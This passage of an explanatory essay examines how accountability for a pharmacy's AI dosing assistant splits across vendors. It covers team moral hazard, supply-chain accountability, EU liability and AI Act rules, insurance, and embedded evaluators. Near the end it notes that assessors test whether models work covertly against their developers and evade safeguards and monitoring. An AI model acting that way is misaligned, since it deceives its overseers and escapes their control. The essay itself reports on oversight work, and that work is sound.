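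| Promise | Best signer | Backing the signer needs | Weakest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: no vendor's staff can obtain the text | Pharmacy | The host's custody of its servers, the chipmaker's keys | Sight: a leak at the host leaves no trace in the app |
| Software: the approved software and model are running | Host | The chipmaker's signature, the developer's published hash | Control: the host can't vouch for the chip or for where the weights came from |
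| Conduct: no dose above the label | Pharmacy | The developer's notice of changes, the supplier's label records | Control: nobody can list everything the model's advice depends on |

The pharmacy can most credibly sign the dosing promise because its own check runs after the model has answered, and it can switch off dosing answers the same day. The model developer has more influence over what the model writes, but it may never see the conversation.

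### Why a shared promise weakens effort

The vendors could instead sign together and share the product's earnings. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) examines teams in which people can observe only the joint result. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of the consequences.

Suppose a model developer and a host each decide how many hours a week to spend looking for faults. With made-up numbers, each hour by either company adds $100 to what the product earns. The hours get steadily more expensive, because the easy faults go first, so a hours cost a company 5a² dollars:

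earnings = 100(a_1 + a_2)

cost to vendor i = 5a_i²

The two companies together do best if each works ten hours, because the tenth hour costs about as much as it earns. But if they split the earnings equally, each gets only $50 from an extra hour while paying the full cost of that hour, so each stops at five hours.

| Arrangement | Hours (developer, host) | Earnings | Total cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
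| Equal split | 5, 5 | $1,000 | $250 | $750 |
| 70/30 split | 7, 3 | $1,000 | $290 | $710 |
| Separate pay for each layer | 10, 10 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Equal split with an outside penalty | 10, 10 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Dividing the earnings differently does not solve this. A company that drops from ten hours to nine saves $95, and earnings fall from $2,000 to $1,900. Nobody can tell which company cut back, so to deter both, the rule must reduce each company's share by at least $95 when earnings fall to $1,900. Those reductions total at least $190, but the amount to be shared falls by only $100. Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, proves more generally that if effort can vary smoothly and more effort always produces more, no rule that shares out exactly the joint result leads every member to choose the best level of effort.

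The problem goes away if the pharmacy can measure what each company's work contributed. It can then pay each company $100 for each hour's worth of improvement, and both will work ten hours. Real measurements are less exact, but they can still help. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), says that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what someone did beyond what the existing signal provides. An attestation that covers the weights adds such information because it directly shows whether the host ran them at 16 bits, which is hard to tell from a count of overdose approvals.

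Some measurements reflect several vendors' work at once. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, if each of n vendors chooses one kind of effort, an efficient rule that shares out exactly the result generally requires more than n/(n − 1) separate measurements. Two vendors would then need three measurements, but six vendors would need only two, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include someone clearly blameless who can receive the others' fines. (The example needed only two for two vendors because each measurement reflected one company's work.)

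The other remedy is to have the companies pay an outsider when earnings fall short. Suppose they still split the earnings equally, but each also pays the outsider half of any shortfall below $2,000. If one company works one hour less, each gets $950 and pays $50. The company that cut back has lost $100 to save $95, so it's better off doing the work. When both work ten hours, the outsider collects nothing.

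Border describes a simpler rule, under which each company gets a fixed bonus if the target is reached and nothing otherwise. A bonus of $600 each would work if each company expected the other to do its ten hours. But if the host expected the developer to do nothing, the host would need 20 hours, at a cost of $2,000, to reach the target alone, so it would do nothing either.

A regulator or a compensation fund for customers would be a better choice than the pharmacy for the outsider who collects the penalties. The pharmacy writes the prompt and the dose check, so it could profit from its own careless work if it collected them.

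Penalties also work less well when failures depend partly on luck. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmström's outside penalty doesn't generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk. A small host may refuse a contract that could bankrupt it over the developer's bug. Rasmusen also analyzes a "massacre" contract, which needs no outsider because it punishes every member but one after a bad result. It can work in more cases than any other rule that keeps all the money in the team, but Google and Amazon seem unlikely to sign one.

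### How accountability gets lost

Measuring each layer assumes someone can see the layers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see its own supply chain. A company usually knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but not the companies further away. The chain may also change from one request to the next, because the output of one service can determine which service gets the data next.

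Cobbe and colleagues define accountability as a relationship in which one party explains its conduct to another that can impose consequences. That relationship fails if the pharmacy doesn't know which company to ask, or if the company it asks doesn't know what records to keep. They argue that often no company can assess the risks reliably, because none knows enough about both how a model was made and how people use it. The pharmacy's trouble with children's syrup is an example.

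They also argue that large providers arrange this to their advantage. A provider with many customers depends on each one much less than that customer depends on the provider, so it can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for the results. Under European data protection law, the facts outweigh the role a contract assigns to a company, but someone has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

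Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found a similar pattern among the people who build these systems. The 27 AI practitioners they interviewed often acknowledged possible harms but considered addressing them someone else's job. One engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing components thought the final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy it. Another participant compared the work to building pipe-making equipment that a buyer then used for gun barrels. Further down the chain, a technical lead whose product depended on Facebook's hardware and store said his company was "putting our foundation on sand".

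Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common the attitude is, but the explanation is plausible, since modularity lets the pharmacy build an assistant quickly but also encourages everyone to ignore the other layers. As an alternative, they propose located accountability, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Engineers would answer for the working relationships they have, without having to foresee every misuse. For example, the model developer's engineers wouldn't be expected to predict the syrup questions, but they would have to investigate when the pharmacy reported a problem with them.

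Other researchers are gloomier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which accountability for AI can't be achieved. Its framework includes the gaps between organizations.

A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, is more hopeful. It agrees that rules aimed at a single company will often be insufficient and unfair. But courts have dealt with harm caused by several parties before, and the review lists several models that are still useful. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the whole loss from any responsible company. Under market-share liability, companies pay in proportion to their sales when nobody can identify whose product did the harm. These models are a good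 way to decide who compensates the customer, but they do less to prevent harm, because a company can pay its share without anyone learning which layer to repair.

### Four positions on who should answer

Lawmakers often favor making one integrator accountable. The EU's AI Act makes a company that puts its name on a high-risk system responsible for the whole system, and Apple has voluntarily accepted similar responsibility for its servers at Google. Customers benefit because they have one company to complain to. Cobbe and colleagues objected to an early draft of the Act because it could make a small business responsible for training it could not inspect, while the company that did the training had no obligations.

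*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the regulated business that uses the AI stays responsible, but its suppliers are also responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the four tests, except that they leave out whether a company can pay.

Cloud companies prefer shared responsibility. Under Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, machines and basic services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as its settings, data and access rules. This division is sensible and helps the pharmacy know which settings to check, but it assigns tasks without guaranteeing a result. If the host's update and the pharmacy's prompt are each harmless alone but together produce an overdose, both companies may still have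 done every task assigned to them.

Nvidia and GSA favor duties that apply to whoever handles the data, which suit promises about privacy better than promises about conduct. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's highest court has held that a company can be a controller under data protection law because of its influence over how others process data, even if it has no access to the data itself. A rule about conduct could similarly assign duties to companies that influence the product's answer.

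The remaining position relies on outsiders who certify or insure the product. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, a company can be certified for how it manages AI. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the assistant's error rate, so it would be weak support for the dosing promise. An insurer has a stronger reason to care about the error rate, because it pays when the product fails. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay out when an AI system performs worse than agreed.

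An insurer has to estimate the failure rate before it can set a price. If the product handles a million sessions a day and meets the pharmacy's target of 1 overdose approval in 100,000 sessions, it would approve 3,650 overdoses a year. If 1 in 1,000 of these leads to a claim for $200,000, the expected cost is about $730,000 a year. But 3,000 clean test sessions rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the expected cost would be $73 million a year. The insurer would have to charge for the uncertainty or demand many more tests.

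Insurance also works best when policyholders' accidents are independent. If a thousand insured products use the same model, one bad update could lead to claims on all of them at once. This is a serious problem for insurers because, as Cobbe and colleagues found, AI supply chains increasingly depend on a few large providers.

An insured pharmacy might also become less careful, so the policy should make it bear some of the loss. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström considers a homeowner who can help prevent a burglary but can't affect how much the burglar takes. The best policy has a fixed deductible and pays for everything above it, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the homeowner's precautions. The pharmacy is in roughly the same position. It can make overdose advice rarer but has little control over how badly a particular customer reacts to the extra tablets.

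### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give a customer harmed by the assistant a claim against several companies at once. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent.

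The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's phone or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The pharmacy would therefore be liable for the assistant much as a carmaker is for a car. (The directive also says that mere information isn't a product. A defendant might argue that bad advice is only information, but this looks like a weak argument when software generated the advice.)

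A company that makes a defective component is liable too, if the manufacturer put that component into the product or agreed to its use. Components include digital services without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. A hosted language model seems to fit this description, so the customer could probably claim against the model developer even without a contract between them. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any commercial activity. If the pharmacy builds such software into the assistant, the pharmacy is liable for the software's defects.

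Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If an overdose causes €300,000 of harm, the customer can claim all of it from the pharmacy, which can then try to recover part of it from the developer. No company can exclude or limit its liability to the customer by contract. The pharmacy may have trouble recovering its money, and it can't recover from a small software supplier if it agreed in advance not to.

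Manufacturers traditionally had a defense if the defect appeared after they released the product. The new directive removes that defense for defects caused by software and updates within their control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue an update. But if the developer changes the model behind a name like chat-latest and the new version starts approving overdoses, the pharmacy can't defend itself by pointing out that the assistant was safe at launch.

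Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the customer shows they are likely. These rules could help customers without access to server logs or model weights.

The directive supports the dosing promise much better than the privacy promise. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of private data. A breach of privacy alone isn't grounds for a claim under it, so a customer whose conversation leaked would normally have to rely on data protection law.

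Holmström's problem can also reappear when the companies divide the bill and together pay exactly the customer's loss. If they agree in advance to split every claim equally, each saves only half of the loss that its extra care prevents. Dividing the bill according to whose layer failed gives them a better reason to be careful, but only if their records can show which layer failed.

### Which regulator supervises a mixed product

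Before anyone is hurt, enforcement depends on regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive authority over many AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both the system and the model. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), this includes cases where the system and the model come from different providers in the same group, and the AI Office can carry out inspections remotely or on site. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (Inside Privacy, 2026).

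The pharmacy and the model developer are separate companies, so a national authority would normally supervise the assistant. The AI Office would still supervise the developer's duties for the general-purpose model. If the assistant counts as a medical device, a national authority would supervise it even if one company had made everything. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists medical devices among the exceptions.

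OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, can therefore have one AI regulator, while the pharmacy's assistant has two. The national authority might find the overdoses but need information about the model that only its developer has. The 2024 text of the Act lets the authority ask the AI Office to help obtain it, but the request adds a step while customers may still be using the product.

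The 2026 amendments also put more pressure on suppliers to cooperate. According to Inside Privacy, the version negotiators agreed in May extends the Act's main fine for high-risk systems to breaches of the duties to share information and to make a written agreement. It also lists AI models among the items that need such an agreement. The Council of the EU adopted the package on June 29.

### Assessors inside the model developers

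Outsiders other than regulators can also examine a developer. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding shares in the company they evaluate. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR sent six people, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

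The first results appeared on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know which findings they have to take on trust.

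OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different assignments:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of monitoring planned |
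| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

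OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and both judgments seem right.

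Embedded assessors see a developer's failures much better than an outsider who tests only the finished model. But they don't control the model, can't stop it, and don't compensate anyone it harms. They also see only one layer of the pharmacy's product. METR could correctly find that a model behaved well throughout training, and the assistant could still approve an overdose because the host had quantized the weights or the pharmacy had added a bad sentence to its prompt.

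*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) supports this point, arguing that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. In the medication assistant, many of those procedures belong to the host and the pharmacy. An assessor of the whole chain would need access to all three companies and permission to compare what it learned at each. The pharmacy could start smaller by asking one assessor to follow a single test question through the app, the host and the model, and to check each company's records against the others'.
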